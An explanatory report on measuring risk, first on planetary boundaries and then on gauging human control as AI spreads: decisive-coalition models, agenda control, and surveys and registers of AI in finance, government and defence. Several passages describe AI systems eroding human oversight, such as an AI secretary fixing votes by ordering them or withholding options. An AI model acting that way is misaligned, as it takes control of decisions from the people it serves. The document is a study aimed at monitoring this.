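The median and the mean of the scores fall on opposite sides of the high-risk line. If novel entities, which have no number, are counted as anything above 1, the median of all 13 scores is 0.76, in the upper part of the zone of increasing risk. Sakschewski and colleagues also publish a median of all 13 variables alongside the count, and they place the planet as a whole at the upper end of this zone. The mean of the 12 variables that have numbers is at least 1.3, well inside the high-risk zone.

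The median is also insensitive to the worst readings. Nitrogen use could double and the median would stay at 0.76.

Counting breached boundaries avoids these problems but has others. The count ignores how far past each boundary we are, so ocean acidification, which is less than 1% over, counts as much as nutrient flows, where nitrogen use is more than two and a half times its limit. The count stayed at seven between 2025 and 2026 even though every breach got worse. It also depends on how researchers group the variables. Nitrogen and phosphorus share one boundary, as do the two climate variables, so the total is seven of nine boundaries but 11 of 13 control variables.

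Neither figure accounts for how the processes affect one another. For example, sulphate particles cool the planet, so cleaner air improves the particle reading but raises radiative forcing. An analyst needs the full table to notice this, and the count is best treated as a summary of that table.

### Does every process have a threshold?

Critics object that several of these processes have no known threshold for the planet as a whole. A global limit makes sense for carbon dioxide because it mixes throughout the atmosphere and adds to warming wherever it is emitted. The effects of nitrogen depend on where it is used. A tonne of fertiliser may feed people in a region with poor soil, while in a region that already uses too much, it may wash into the sea and help create a dead zone. Moving the tonne from the second region to the first would do a lot of good without changing the global total.

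Airborne particles are an even clearer case. Their control variable is the difference in particle levels between the northern and southern hemispheres, and it is within the boundary. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) notes that some regions, such as South Asia, nevertheless exceed the boundary. The difference would also shrink if the cleaner hemisphere became as polluted as the other. Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not fully capture the health risks of fine particles.

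Defenders of the framework reply that a boundary need not be a tipping point. Sakschewski and colleagues expect gradual changes, interactions between processes or tipping points beyond a boundary, all more likely as the breach grows. Thompson recounts that Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision, compared the boundaries to blood pressure. High blood pressure raises the risk of a heart attack but does not guarantee one. Researchers have also begun to map the freshwater limits by river basin, which partly answers the complaint about global totals.

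This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the framework predicts a sudden collapse at each boundary. But if the risk rises smoothly, nothing in the data singles out 62 million tonnes of nitrogen over 55 or 70, so someone has to choose the limit.

A limit can also be read as permission to do harm up to that level. The boundary for extinctions is 10 per million species per year, so if the Earth has eight million species, 80 could die out every year without breaching it. Sakschewski and colleagues say that the framework complements species protection and other local measures and does not replace them, but a government could still use the global figure as an excuse to neglect those measures.

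### Who decides what is safe

Two scientists who agree on exactly how risk rises with carbon dioxide can still set different boundaries because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Rockström told Mongabay that when the consequences would be catastrophic, people should act on any probability above 1%. His example was a shutdown of the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe, which he thinks has a probability closer to 10% this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had rated a shutdown as unlikely, with medium confidence, but he argues that later research points to a higher risk.

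Under the earlier rule for setting thresholds, acting on a 1% risk is worthwhile only if it would prevent damage of more than 100 times the cost. Many people would accept that for a major ocean current, but they might not for a moderate change in soil moisture. The people who pay for the precaution also may not be the ones it protects. A farmer who has to use less fertiliser loses income now, while much of the benefit goes to people near a distant coast.

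Researchers can reasonably defend their caution on the grounds that farming and cities have a long record of success only in Holocene conditions, so moving far from those conditions is risky. The researchers also publish the high-risk lines, which a reader willing to accept more risk can use instead. By that standard, the 2026 count would be four of nine boundaries crossed.

The people who set the planetary boundaries also assess whether they have been crossed, and they want governments to act on the results. In the foreword to the 2025 report, the oceanographer Sylvia Earle calls it "more than data" and "a call to action". Outsiders therefore need to be able to redo the calculations, even if the figures are right. They can do so for ocean acidification, where the baseline, the percentage and the measurement are all public, but not for novel entities, where there is no calculation to redo.

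### Sharing a global limit among countries

Governments make most environmental rules within their own borders, so a global limit is of little use to them until someone divides it among countries, and the science does not determine how to do that.

The nitrogen boundary of 62 million tonnes a year is about 7.6 kg for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, compared with about 20 kg now. Suppose two countries each have 10% of the world's population. The first accounts for 25% of current nitrogen use, about 41 million tonnes, and the second for 2%, about 3.3 million tonnes.

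| Rule | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per person | Cut by 85%, to 6.2 million tonnes | May rise by 88%, to 6.2 million tonnes |
| Equal percentage cut | Cut by 62%, to 15.5 million tonnes | Cut by 62%, to 1.2 million tonnes |

Either rule would meet the global limit if every country followed it, but the second country's allowance is five times larger under one than under the other. Trade complicates the accounting further. If the first country grows soybeans for export, it could argue that the nitrogen should count against whoever eats them.

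New Zealand and many European countries have used the framework to assess their global environmental impact, and Amsterdam has produced a "City Portrait" that relates the city's impact to the boundaries, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025). Tiina Häyhä, who co-wrote the 2025 report's chapter on such uses, describes them as still fragmented and calls for stronger ways to hold governments and companies to their pledges.

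The ozone layer shows that a binding agreement can work. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone, and ozone is now one of only two processes still within their boundaries, although Down To Earth reports that its recovery has slowed. The planetary-boundaries framework did not produce this result, because governments adopted the protocol in 1987, 22 years before the first planetary boundaries were proposed and the same year that carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm.

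## Proposals for measuring human influence over decisions

Scientists measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, but there is no unit for how much say people have in decisions. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed ways to measure it. Most proposals count either the actions AI systems take or the parties whose agreement a decision needs. Critics would rather test what people can still achieve.

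### Measures for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues, who developed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, suggest indicators for each of the three systems they worry about. They list the indicators briefly and leave most of the definitions open, although the measurements would depend largely on those definitions.

One proposed economic indicator is the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, as a proxy for who directs companies. The result depends on which decisions count as major. Suppose a bank's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a year, while its directors decide ten policy questions, including how much risk those loans may carry. If all these decisions count equally, AI makes 99.9% of them, but if only the policy questions count as major, AI's share is zero. The indicator could also understate AI's influence. If the directors approve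 whatever strategy an AI system drafts, a count based on signatures would show full human control.

Another proposed measure is unsupervised AI spending, the money AI systems spend without a person's approval. It would serve as a proxy for the resources AI controls. A sum of money is easier to define than a "major decision", but a large sum may be harmless. For example, a supermarket can let software reorder bread and milk within a budget that a manager sets and can cut at any time. A small sum may also be meaningless, because a company could reduce it to zero by having a clerk approve every purchase. A clerk who approved 10,000 purchases in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each.

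Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of GDP, separately from the shares of labour and capital. Labour's share in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would stand out. Working out how much of the fall went to AI would be much harder, because a company's owners receive the money its software earns, and statisticians would have to decide how much of the profit to credit to the software.

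One proposed measure of human influence over the ideas in circulation is the share of widely consumed content that people mainly create. Suppose AI writes 900 of a news site's 1,000 articles, but readers spend 95% of their time on the 100 that people wrote. The human share is 10% by number of articles and 95% by reading time. The indicator would be closer to the second figure because it covers only widely consumed content. Neither figure shows who chose what readers saw. If an algorithm decides which human-written articles reach an audience, the indicator could stay near 100% while people lose much of their influence over culture.

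The complexity of legislation, proposed as a sign of whether people can still understand the law, seems the weakest of these proxies. Legislators wrote impenetrable tax laws long before AI, and a long law with examples can be clearer than a short one without them. A more direct test would have shopkeepers explain what a new regulation requires of them, first on their own and then with an AI assistant. The difference between their two scores would show how much they depend on AI to understand the rules. Kulveit and colleagues regard this dependence as a loss in itself.

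Another proposal is to track how influence in one system turns into influence in another, for instance by recording AI's role in lobbying. Separate figures for the economy and the state could both look stable while companies used AI to write most of the submissions that regulators read.

### Counting whose agreement is needed

Another approach is to ask which groups of people or AI systems could settle a decision. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), the mathematician Alvin Moon and the RAND researcher Boudreaux model this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide things together. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave it unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of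 the minimal ones, and their composition.

In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The makeup of these coalitions changes as AI systems replace people on the committee.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
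| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a committee of five people that decides by simple majority, ten different groups of three can carry a vote. Giving one seat to an AI system removes six of these all-human groups, more than all later AI seats combined, even though people still hold four of the five votes. With two AI seats, the three remaining people can still decide alone, but only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can decide alone if they all agree.

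Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. People may lose their place in decisions, AI systems may gain a place, or AI systems may control which options people consider. Replacing a committee member with an AI system combines the first two.

Minimal coalitions can also get smaller while remaining entirely human. Suppose a company uses AI to do the committee's preparatory work and cuts the committee from five people to three. The committee then has three minimal coalitions of two people each, whereas a decision used to take three people. The change shows up in the size of the coalitions but not in their composition.

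The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Any group that can settle a question must include that whole coalition, so each of its members has a veto and nobody outside it has any influence. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far the world is from this state.

The number of minimal coalitions is a poor guide to that distance by itself, though. There is only one such coalition if three AI systems must all approve every decision, but also if a founder holds most of a company's votes, or if five business partners have agreed to act only unanimously. The partners have given up no influence to AI, and any of them can block a decision. An analyst therefore also needs to know the coalition's size and composition.

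For high-stakes areas such as military applications, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. In the committee of five, requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would allow two AI seats, while requiring a majority of people would allow only one. The model does not determine how much human presence is enough, so that remains a decision for people to make.

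Voting rules also leave out how members behave. Coleman (1968) cautioned in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that analysing the power that rules give helps predict behaviour but is not enough on its own. Suppose the committee has two AI seats that run the same model and so always vote the same way. A proposal they support needs only one of the three people to pass, while one they oppose needs all three. The table treats the two AI systems as independent members and so understates their influence. It also overstates human influence if one of the people simply follows the AI's advice, which seeded-error tests can help reveal.

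### When AI controls the agenda

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways. The AI system shapes the options that people see without casting a vote, and they may never learn what it left out. Whether this changes the coalition counts depends on how "decisive" is defined.

Suppose first that a coalition is decisive if its votes can settle a choice between the available options. Five people advised by an AI secretary then still have ten minimal decisive coalitions, all made up of humans. But the secretary may be able to determine the result just by choosing the order of the votes.

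Imagine that the committee must choose one of three lending policies, A, B or C, by comparing two at a time. Its members rank them as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

Policy A beats policy B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If the secretary schedules B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. So if the members vote for the policy they prefer at each stage, the secretary can produce any of the three results without hiding an option or casting a vote.

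Now suppose a coalition is decisive only if it can also bring its preferred option before the committee. If every proposal needs the AI system's approval to get there, a new policy needs the AI system and any three people. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now has four members, including the AI system. The AI system can block a new policy but cannot impose one, because three people can still vote any proposal down.

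The broader definition is more useful for monitoring because the narrower one misses agenda control. It is also harder to apply, because voting records do not list proposals that never reached a vote. An organisation could check a random sample of decisions by asking people to draw up their own options before they see the AI system's list. If the list regularly left out options that they considered serious, that would be evidence of agenda control.

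### When more AI means more human power

The LessWrong post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises a basic objection to many of these proposals, which is that AI adoption figures do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all their code may simply be getting more done, which many people would welcome. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the difficulty and include how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement in their list of open research questions.

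The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect metrics of AI's influence over important functions in society, along with news on the subject. But even a perfect measure of AI's influence would not show how much influence people still had, because the two need not add up to 100%. For example, a doctor who uses a reliable diagnostic system may be able to treat more patients as she intends, so that both she and the system have more influence over the patients' health.

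*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also mentions formal measures of power. A simple version asks how likely someone would be to succeed at each of many goals they might have, and takes the average:

power = Σ (probability of having the goal × best achievable chance of reaching it)

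Suppose a bank is equally likely to want any of four lending policies next year. Its staff, working by hand, have a 60% chance of carrying out whichever policy it chooses, so its power is 0.6. The bank then buys an AI system that has a 95% chance of carrying out the present policy, and it lets most of its loan officers go. If its chance of carrying out any of the other three policies falls to 20%, its power drops to 0.39. But if the bank can reset the AI system to follow any of the four policies equally well, its power rises to 0.95. An adoption figure would be 100% in both cases, because AI settles every application.

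The main practical difficulty is choosing the goals and their probabilities. If the bank counted only its present policy, both versions of the AI system would score 0.95, and the scores would not show the loss of flexibility.

A formal measure can also overstate people's power if it counts options they don't know how to use. The post gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person could in principle do almost anything, but has little real power. Testing whether people can predict what a system will do may therefore help. The post contrasts an artist who can produce the picture she has in mind with someone who prompts an AI image generator and chooses among the results, a role closer to a curator's.

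Another suggestion is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. Surveys are cheap, but Boudreaux warns that losing agency might feel like a convenience or even a relief. People could therefore report that all is well when they are most dependent.

The post's last suggestion is to send human overseers examples they should flag and see whether they do. A reply points out that this works best for failures the tester expects and can easily imitate. The test can miss an institution that detects a problem correctly but responds slowly or avoids responding for fear of legal liability.

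Boudreaux proposes tracking trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. These measures relate more directly to decisions than adoption figures do, but they also need interpretation. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking the recommendations or that the recommendations have improved. Boudreaux and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

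### Control as the ability to set and reach goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever people do. The paper draws on engineering, management and cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation) to identify four things that control requires.

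| Requirement | What it means | How AI could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | People can choose goals and change them later | A recommendation system draws someone into extremism, and they abandon productive goals |
| A working control loop | People or their systems can observe what is happening, decide what to do and act | Biased facial recognition gives the police false information |
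| Requisite variety | There is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | Fake evidence overwhelms a court |
| Goal alignment | The different parts of an organisation pursue compatible goals | A chatbot offers discounts that break company policy |

This account covers cases in which people lose control without AI gaining any. Suppose a court can examine 50 disputed recordings a week and normally receives 40. Once anyone can produce convincing fakes, it receives 200 and can examine only a quarter of them. Human judges still decide every case, and no AI system has authority over them, so a count of decisive coalitions would not change. But the judges are less able to reach the right verdicts. A simple indicator would be the number of disputed recordings divided by the number the court can examine, which rises from 0.8 to 4 in this example.

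Chin and colleagues also stress that control depends on whose goals are at stake and at what level. A bank's directors may control its total lending without being able to explain any single refusal. An applicant who cannot find out why the bank refused her has little control over her own case, even if the system serves the directors well. An indicator of "human control" that doesn't specify whose control it measures, and at what level, would hide this difference.

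Such a broad definition makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI because, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, people could lose control in this sense long before AI existed. They also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible or reliable, so two analysts could reach different conclusions about the same organisation. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* goes further and counts any loss of causal influence by people, or by values they endorse, as disempowerment. Its examples include national school curricula that suit some pupils badly, and associations whose members pay a monthly fee but no longer take part.

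To measure AI's effect, an analyst would need measurements from before an organisation adopted it, and preferably from similar organisations that had not. If the court's backlog was already growing before convincing fakes appeared, the analyst should not attribute all of the later increase to AI.

### Which people keep their influence

Some people doubt that humanity as a whole would gradually lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI (AI that does not reliably pursue what people want) or end with a few people holding power.

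The economic part of the argument is that even if human labour became worthless, some people would still own companies, land and other assets, and the income from AI would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages. People with money would still shape culture through what they chose to watch and read. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers to help them avoid it. The post's rough guess is that universal disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

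The guess has no data behind it, but the distinction affects what an indicator should measure. Suppose 300 elected councillors used to decide a region's public spending, and three executives now do so with the help of AI. Every coalition that can decide the spending is still human, so an indicator that only distinguishes people from AI would miss the change. A useful indicator would also record how many people can take part in a decision and whether the people affected can remove the decision-makers.

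The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over events. On this view, preserving human decision-making for its own sake would be a serious mistake. That is a strong reason not to treat every delegated decision as a loss. But good results today do not show that people could intervene if the AI system's decisions later got worse.

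The post also argues that gradual problems leave time to respond, so much of the work can wait until people understand them better. That may be true if people notice the problems and can still act on them. But the post describes how people could come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and then dismiss rigorous studies of those systems' failings. Neither opinion surveys nor the AI systems' own reports would then be reliable evidence that people were still in control.

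Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The earlier test, in which a bank's staff process a week's loan applications without AI, would help the bank assess this, especially if it also counted the staff's mistakes. The result would be useful even to someone who expects AI to make better decisions than people, because it would indicate how well the bank could manage without AI if that expectation were wrong.

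## Surveys and registers: AI in finance, administration and defence

Most of the proposed measures require knowing which organisations use AI and what they use it for. To find out, an authority can send organisations a questionnaire or make them list their systems in a register. Financial authorities mostly rely on questionnaires, while several governments have set up registers for their own departments.

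### What financial authorities collect

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Early in 2025 it asked its members how they monitor AI, and 28 authorities from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation replied. The Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority collect data on AI use, but fewer than half do so every year and none more often.

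The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran surveys in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and a two-year interval is slow for this technology. In 2024, foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) made up 17% of the AI uses that firms reported. By 2026, generative AI, a closely related category, made up 56% of reported systems, so most of the shift happened between two surveys.

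Authorities also define AI differently, and a few have no definition. The board found that even firms answering the same question classify bought and adapted models differently, with some reporting them as third-party models and others as their own. If four of a bank's ten AI systems are adapted from a supplier's model, its reported dependence on suppliers could be 40% or zero, depending on the classification.

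A small majority of the surveys are voluntary, which creates the same problem as selective testing for resistant bacteria. If firms that use AI are more likely to reply than firms with little to report, the survey will overstate adoption. It could also understate adoption if firms with badly managed AI systems prefer not to answer. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to simple questions that firms without much to report could answer quickly.

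### The indicators on offer

The Financial Stability Board lists a few dozen indicators that authorities could use. Four of them bear most directly on delegation and control.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses, by activity, type of AI and importance | Where firms have delegated work | Firms judge importance for themselves |
| Number of critical services that depend on one provider, or on closely connected ones | How much would stop if that provider failed | Firms may not know their suppliers' suppliers |
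| Number of firms using the same pre-trained model | Whether many firms might make the same mistake | The same model can do very different jobs |
| Degree of automated decision-making | How often a person takes part in a decision | Taking part can mean very little |

An authority has to get most of this information from the firms. Where that is too difficult, the board suggests proxies from public sources, such as job advertisements, technology spending and patents.

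Patents can be a misleading proxy for delegation to AI. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. The AI-related share of all their applications grew for most of the decade, then levelled off in the last three years, as generative AI spread. A bank that buys access to another company's model has nothing to patent, so patents may track invention well without measuring delegation.

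Assessing how critical an AI service is requires understanding how the system fits into the firm's operations, which takes more than a questionnaire. Few authorities attempt this assessment, and those that do tend to accept the firms' own ratings. A bank might give a low criticality rating to a system that summarises loan applications because an officer makes the decision, even if the officer reads only the summary.

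### When many firms use the same model

Authorities have made the most progress in monitoring dependence on outside suppliers, where they could build on existing rules. They have made much less progress on the risk that AI systems at different firms will react in the same way and so move markets together. The board concedes that direct indicators of this risk, such as a measure of how AI models interact or stress test results, are "not currently available".

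Supervisors who examine firms one at a time would have trouble seeing that many of them follow the same model. Suppose ten investment funds each sell their shares in a company on one day in ten. If they decide independently, at least eight of them will sell on the same day about once in 2.7 million days. If all ten follow the same model, this happens one day in ten. Each fund's record looks the same in both cases, so a supervisor has to compare records across funds to tell the difference.

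Counting the firms that use each model is the most practical substitute. The count can overstate the danger, because one fund may use a language model to choose shares while another uses it to tidy up emails, or understate it, because models from different companies may have been trained on much the same data.

Another method is to study markets when ChatGPT goes offline, since an outage cuts off all its users at once and traders don't choose when it happens. The board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This is decent evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT when they traded, but weaker evidence that it made them trade alike, since volume would also change if it had been giving each of them different ideas.

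The board says there is still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlation affects markets. Without a direct indicator, though, it would be hard to tell whether the correlation is harmless or its effects have gone unmeasured.

### How much autonomy British firms report

The 2026 British survey, which the two authorities published on 26 October, has the most detailed recent figures on delegation in finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024. But Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so part of the increase may not be real. The results also describe only the firms that took part.

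Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The agents mostly supported decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2% of firms, or about two of the 105, reported agents with broad autonomy, and one more firm would have raised the figure to 3%.

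The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but this was a share of AI uses, so the matching figures do not show whether anything had changed. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A further 55% involved some automated decision-making, and in 24% of those the system could make a range of decisions alone but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones.

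If 100 firms have 20 AI systems each, and two of the firms have one autonomous system apiece, then 2% of firms have an autonomous system but only 0.1% of systems are autonomous. If 40 firms have one apiece, the shares are 40% of firms and 2% of systems. So the two British figures are compatible with a large rise in autonomy, a large fall, or no change.

Counting firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank. In 2026, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly important, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of those ten let its agents approve loans on their own, the share of firms with autonomous agents would barely change.

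The survey has a more useful question about which actions firms would let agents take. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. A supervisor can track specific actions like these across surveys much more easily than "broad autonomy", which each firm has to interpret.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). If firms move towards approving only some actions, an indicator will have to record which ones. A survey of firms is a poor way to find out whether the person who approves an action really controls the outcome.

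### Suppliers and exit plans

The British survey may be more informative about whether firms could manage without their AI suppliers. Third-party systems made up 17% of reported AI uses in 2022 and 33% in 2024. In 2026 they were 39% of reported systems and 53% of the highly important ones, so firms depend more on outside suppliers for the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

Firms also understand third-party AI less well. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party AI. Most of the others relied on their suppliers' assurances and on contracts. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation after a failure, but the bank still needs another way to process loan applications in the meantime.

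The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79%. Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

The share of firms with a tested exit plan is probably the closest these surveys come to an indicator of control, because it measures what firms have shown they can do. It would be more useful if the surveys defined "tested", since a bank learns far more by moving one day's work to another supplier than by having managers talk through the plan in a meeting. Even a successful move to another AI supplier doesn't show that the bank could work without AI.

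### One technology, three adoption rates

Two 2026 surveys in Hong Kong measured the use of agents and found rates far below the British 80%. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates, and found that 30% of respondents had adopted agents and another 25% were running trials, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. A research institute that surveyed financial institutions between January and July put adoption at 13%, according to Zhou (2026), *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*.

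Some of the difference between 13% and 30% may be real growth, because the regulator's survey took place in July and August. But it sampled large groups, which tend to adopt AI earlier, and the two surveys may have defined "agent" differently. These figures therefore don't show whether British firms delegate more than those in Hong Kong.

### What a change of wording can do

The clearest case of a definition changing an indicator comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all kinds every two weeks. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it began asking about use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements would have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

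EIG, an American research group, puts the share of firms using AI at 10% in September 2025 under the old wording of the survey question and 17.3% in November under the new one. A government shutdown stopped the Census Bureau from collecting data from 1 October to 13 November, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so the two versions were never asked at the same time.

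Real growth can explain only a little of the jump. Under the old wording, adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or about 0.65 points every two months. At that rate, the new question accounts for more than 6.5 of the 7.3 points. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to nearly double in two months and then almost stop growing, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from December to the following May.

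The new wording affected industries differently, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.73 would not make them comparable with the new ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports the size of the jump in several industries, from which readers can work out the approximate levels before and after.

| Industry | Old wording | New wording | Increase |
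|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 47% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 159% |

Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, and less than three times as likely under the new one. That makes sense if manufacturers mostly used AI in their offices and not on the production line. The bureau could have measured the effect of the change properly by asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months. An authority that expects to revise its definition of an AI agent could plan to run the old and new definitions side by side in the same way.

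The unit a survey counts matters as much as its wording. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI. That November, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted some form of AI. Allen attributes much of the difference to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers, so if all of them and no others used AI, adoption would be under 1% by firm and over 56% by employment.

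All these figures count use, which can be slight. In the survey behind the 78%, the most common answer about frequency, given by 35% of respondents, was up to one hour a week. A firm could count as an adopter whether its manager occasionally asks a chatbot a minor question or its software decides every refund. Such surveys are useful for finding where to look for delegation, but they do not measure it.

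### Public registers in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands

One advantage of a register over an anonymous survey is that it names each system, so a journalist or auditor who learns of a system from another source can check whether it is listed.

British government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A record must state what the tool does, who is responsible for it, how it fits into a decision, how often officials use it, how people review its output, and how someone can appeal. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025.

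American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, including many internal ones. Each entry states the system's purpose and stage of development. The 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses and also identified uses that could affect people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that 15 of the 20 inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

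The Dutch register covers algorithms more broadly, including some simple ones that few people would call AI. Its entries describe a system's purpose, legal basis, data and risks, and the part people play in its decisions. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, including experiments. Only 5% of them were in the register.

The Dutch audit is the most useful of the three for judging a register because it estimates coverage. The British total of 33 could have meant that departments used few qualifying tools or that they failed to report them. The American inventory includes many uses that the British standard leaves out, so its 50-fold larger total does not show that American agencies use 50 times as much AI.

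A growing register is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the Dutch government registered all 433 systems next year, the number of registered AI systems would rise about twentyfold even if no new systems were introduced. Auditing the same organisations every year would distinguish better reporting from greater use. To keep the audit small, auditors could visit a random sample of offices, list the systems they find, and check how many are registered.

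### The planned European database

The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether someone is creditworthy or eligible for benefits. Companies that supply these systems will have to register them, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. Systems for policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public.

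Private users have no general duty to register. If one supplier sells a credit-scoring system to 200 banks, the database may hold a single entry for it, which would not show how many banks use the system or how many applicants it assesses. The database will therefore be a better record of which high-risk products exist than of how much Europeans have delegated to them.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, so the EU register will probably take longer to gather a useful number of entries. Many organisations will adopt high-risk systems in the meantime, leaving researchers without a baseline from before adoption. National registers could fill part of the gap, but they cover only public bodies and depend on how well those bodies report.

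### Defence

Armed forces publish rules about autonomy more readily than facts about its use. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires weapons designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

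The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, so an operator might switch it on and supervise it without approving each shot. That flexibility is reasonable, but it means an outsider cannot tell from the policy how much judgement anyone exercised on a particular day.

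Official registers mostly leave out defence. The federal guidance for the 2024 US inventory did not require the Department of Defense to list its uses individually, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Independent researchers have tried to fill the gap from open sources. For a 2017 study of autonomy in weapon systems, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compiled a dataset of several hundred military systems, recording what each could do without a person. Such a dataset can show which functions designers are automating, but it covers weapons that companies advertise for export much better than secret ones. Manufacturers may also exaggerate what their weapons can do, and an army may never use the autonomous mode of a weapon it has bought.

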